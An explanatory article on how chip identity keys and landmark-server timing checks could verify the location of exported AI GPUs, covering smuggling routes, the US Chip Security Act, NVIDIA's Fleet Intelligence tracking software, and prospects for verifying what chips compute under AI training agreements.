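CHIPS Alliance claims that a chip's new owner doesn't have to keep the previous owner's identity, because Caliptra's owner fuses can give the chip a new local identity key. But the original identity key doesn't change, so anyone who recorded its certificate before the sale can still recognise the chip if they can request that certificate again.

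## Can identity keys show where AI chips are and what they run?

A permanent identity key makes a GPU easy to track, which helps governments that control exports. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this by buying the chips legally elsewhere. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the GPUs, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, has too few staff to track every shipment.

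AI policy researchers also want evidence of what chips compute. If countries or companies agreed to limit the training of large models, each would want to check that the others were complying. Identity keys are much closer to showing where a chip is than to showing what it computes.

### Measuring distance with a signature

The main proposal uses landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known locations:

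1. The landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature and the chip's certificates.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Because it travels to the chip and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between the chip and the server. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

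Suppose the server is in Singapore and a GPU's owner says the GPU is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there over fibre takes at least 26 ms. A reply within 10 ms rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China. A radio link is faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, but a GPU that replies by radio within 10 ms can still be no more than 1,500 km away.

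Real replies are slower than these minimums because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can't make a distant chip look close, but they can make the check inconclusive. The Hygon processor in the TLSLatch test took about 3.4 ms to generate a report, which would add 340 km to the bound. If an honest GPU in Kuala Lumpur replies after 30 ms, the reply shows only that the GPU is within 3,000 km of the server, an area that includes Shenzhen.

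The method works less well near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 ms to be sure a chip was still in Vietnam. To reply that fast, the chip could agree on a secret with the server beforehand and answer the timed nonce with a short keyed hash. The H100's existing session keys wouldn't work, because the driver also has them and the owner controls the driver. A chip would probably need new firmware to support this exchange.

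IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a delay-based check is feasible using software alone and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Transformer, a demonstration on H100s has succeeded.

### Can smugglers get around it?

The table shows what a smuggler could try against the server in Singapore, assuming that the server accepts only replies within 10 ms.

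| What the smuggler does | Fastest possible reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the GPU in Kuala Lumpur | 3 ms | Pass |
| Moves the GPU to Shenzhen | 26 ms | Fail |
| Moves the GPU to Shenzhen and relays messages through a computer in Kuala Lumpur | 28 ms | Fail |
| Moves the GPU to Shenzhen and copies its key to a computer in Kuala Lumpur | 3 ms | Pass |

A relay can fool a user about which machine they are connected to, but it doesn't help here because it only makes the signal's path longer. The nonce has to be unpredictable, or the GPU in Shenzhen could sign answers in advance for the computer in Kuala Lumpur to store.

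The last row shows why the check needs an identity key. The timing shows only that something nearby replied, so without a secret key in the chip, any computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer. A signature made with that key shows which GPU replied. If the server has a list of keys and tests each one, a smuggler who ships 10,000 GPUs to China can't leave one behind to answer for the rest. IAPS recommends combining the check with a central chip registry.

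Stealing the key is also less useful to a smuggler than to someone who wants to read prompts, because reading the fuses would probably destroy the GPU, and the smuggler needs it to work. A software flaw that reveals keys without damaging the chips is a greater danger, because a smuggler could use it on thousands of chips.

It is easier to disconnect the GPU so that it never responds. The server can't tell whether an unresponsive GPU is in China, broken or switched off, so someone has to investigate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive. Inspectors could at least use a list of unresponsive GPUs to decide where to go first. The same report argues that a check can be worth having even if smugglers can evade it, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive. That is a fair standard because export controls already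 rely on raising costs.

A location check doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese companies can rent GPUs that are legally in Malaysia, and those GPUs would pass the check. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that this kind of renting supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that caps these rentals. To enforce the cap, the department will need cloud companies' customer records as well as the chips' locations.

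### The Chip Security Act

Members of both main US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify that their AI chips haven't been diverted. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed it.

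The Act is now close to becoming law. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. In November, the Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

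The details may still change, but Eastland's sources say that the late negotiations altered little. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version in June that gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips. It lists several options:

- inspectors visit the site or take an inventory;
- a trusted company, normally American, that controls the chips certifies that it can account for all of them;
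- a landmark server measures the delay to each chip;
- the exporter uses another method that the department finds convincing.

The bill calls the company's statement an "attestation", but no chip signs it. Exporters could therefore comply with the Act without using identity keys. They may prefer landmark servers, because a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest option, according to Infobae. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the Act to add work for 10 full-time employees at BIS.

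Huizenga's version also states that nothing in it directs the department to require kill switches, hardware changes, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area, but it doesn't forbid them. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. An identity key could identify the chip, but the chip would also need firmware that stopped it from working without a licence.

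### What NVIDIA's software checks

NVIDIA already has a tool that reports where its GPUs are. The customer installs an agent program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power use and faults to Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA cloud service. NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 and described it as optional and unable to change a GPU's settings.

It has since become compulsory for some customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region now have to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the US. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA as saying that customers can use the tool to verify their products' identity and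 location for BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the new rule applies to only some overseas providers.

NVIDIA hasn't explained in detail how the tool locates GPUs. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cites an NVIDIA official saying it would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the communication delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a report that this method is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. But NVIDIA's technical description of the released product doesn't mention measuring delay, and describes only the usual attestation through NVIDIA's remote verifier, run daily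 or on demand.

The difference matters because the customer controls the server that runs the agent. If NVIDIA times the GPU's own signature, the bounds above apply. If it times only the agent's messages, a smuggler could run the agent in Kuala Lumpur and have it forward signed evidence from a GPU in Shenzhen a little later. The signature would be valid, and the GPU would appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

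Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor an H100, but it gives NVIDIA no signed evidence of which H100 it is. This leaves out a model that smugglers are known to handle, since vendors in Shenzhen have openly sold H100s.

### Tracking, disabling and backdoors

NVIDIA accepts tracking software but opposes any means of disabling a chip remotely. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that attackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave the authorities a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and its existence made users less confident that their systems were secure. NVIDIA distinguishes kill switches from optional software that the customer controls. That distinction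 is harder to maintain now that the company requires some customers to install Fleet Intelligence, although the software can't switch off a GPU.

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the US a backdoor into secure systems. NVIDIA denies this, according to TRT World.

NVIDIA's security argument is strong against Foster's licences, because someone who stole the key used to sign them, or blocked the licensing server, might be able to shut down thousands of GPUs, including some in hospitals. The argument is much weaker against a landmark server, which receives a signature and cannot control the chip. The software that answers the server could still contain a bug, but customers can inspect the Fleet Intelligence agent because its source code is public.

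Location checks also raise a privacy concern, since the landmark's operator learns which chip answered, when, and from what internet address. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that the operator learns nothing about the user's work, which is true if the server only sends nonces and times the replies. An IETF draft, *V-GAP* (2026), would reveal even less. It uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a machine is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates. But an owner who can feed the machine false coordinates could produce a valid proof for a machine outside the zone.

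### Proving what a chip computed

Early versions of the Chip Security Act covered more than chip location. The 2025 *Chip Security Act* from Rep. Huizenga's office directed the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods", or ways to check what a chip is computing. ITI, a technology industry group, objected in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even hinting that chips might report this to the US government would worsen foreign customers' worries about privacy and security. The phrase "workload verification methods" does not appear in Huizenga's June 2026 version.

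An AI agreement would need this kind of evidence, but a GPU's report doesn't cover the user's program or model. The table lists what would be needed to fill the gaps.

| What an inspector wants to know | Is it in today's GPU report? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip it is, and its firmware and settings | Yes | Nothing new |
| Which program and model it is running | No | A confidential VM with approved software that records them |
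| How much computation it has done | No | New firmware, and possibly a new hardware counter |
| Whether it was training a model or answering prompts | No | New firmware or approved software, and an agreed test to tell them apart |
| Which chips worked together | No | Signed records of the traffic between chips |

The second row is possible with today's hardware. A developer could run an approved program in a confidential VM, and the program could hash the model file before loading it. The CPU's report would cover the program and the hash. An inspector could then confirm that the model was one the developer had registered, without seeing its weights. This proves what happened in that VM, but does not show what the developer's other GPUs are running, or what the same GPU runs an hour later.

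Verifying a limit on training requires evidence about everything a developer runs, because no single GPU's report would look unusual during a banned run. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That GPU performs about 10²¹ operations in a 30-day month, so a banned run would take about 96,000 GPUs for one month, or 32,000 for three.

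Each GPU could instead count its operations and include the total in its signed report. The inspector would subtract last quarter's total from this quarter's and add up the results for all the developer's GPUs. If the sum for the quarter were 6 × 10²⁵, no run within that quarter could have exceeded the limit, and the inspector wouldn't need to know anything about the programs. If the sum were 3 × 10²⁶, the developer might have broken the agreement or just answered many prompts. The inspector would then need to know which chips worked together and on what.

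The method depends on a complete list of the developer's GPUs, because the sum would omit any in a hidden data centre. The count would also have to survive resets and power cuts, and the owner must not be able to lower it. The H100's normal confidential mode turns off its performance counters to prevent leaks. A single total per quarter would leak far less than those counters could, though a competitor could still learn from it how much computing a developer does.

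Evasion is a more serious objection to verifying what chips run than to verifying where they are. The party under inspection owns the machines, can open them in private, and may be a government with its own chip laboratories. The CPU's report is the weakest part, because a developer who forged one could run any program and report an approved one. TEE.fail demonstrated such a forgery. A counter inside the GPU, with its readings signed by the GPU's own key, would avoid that attack. But a developer with 32,000 GPUs might well sacrifice a few to look for a flaw that worked on all the others.
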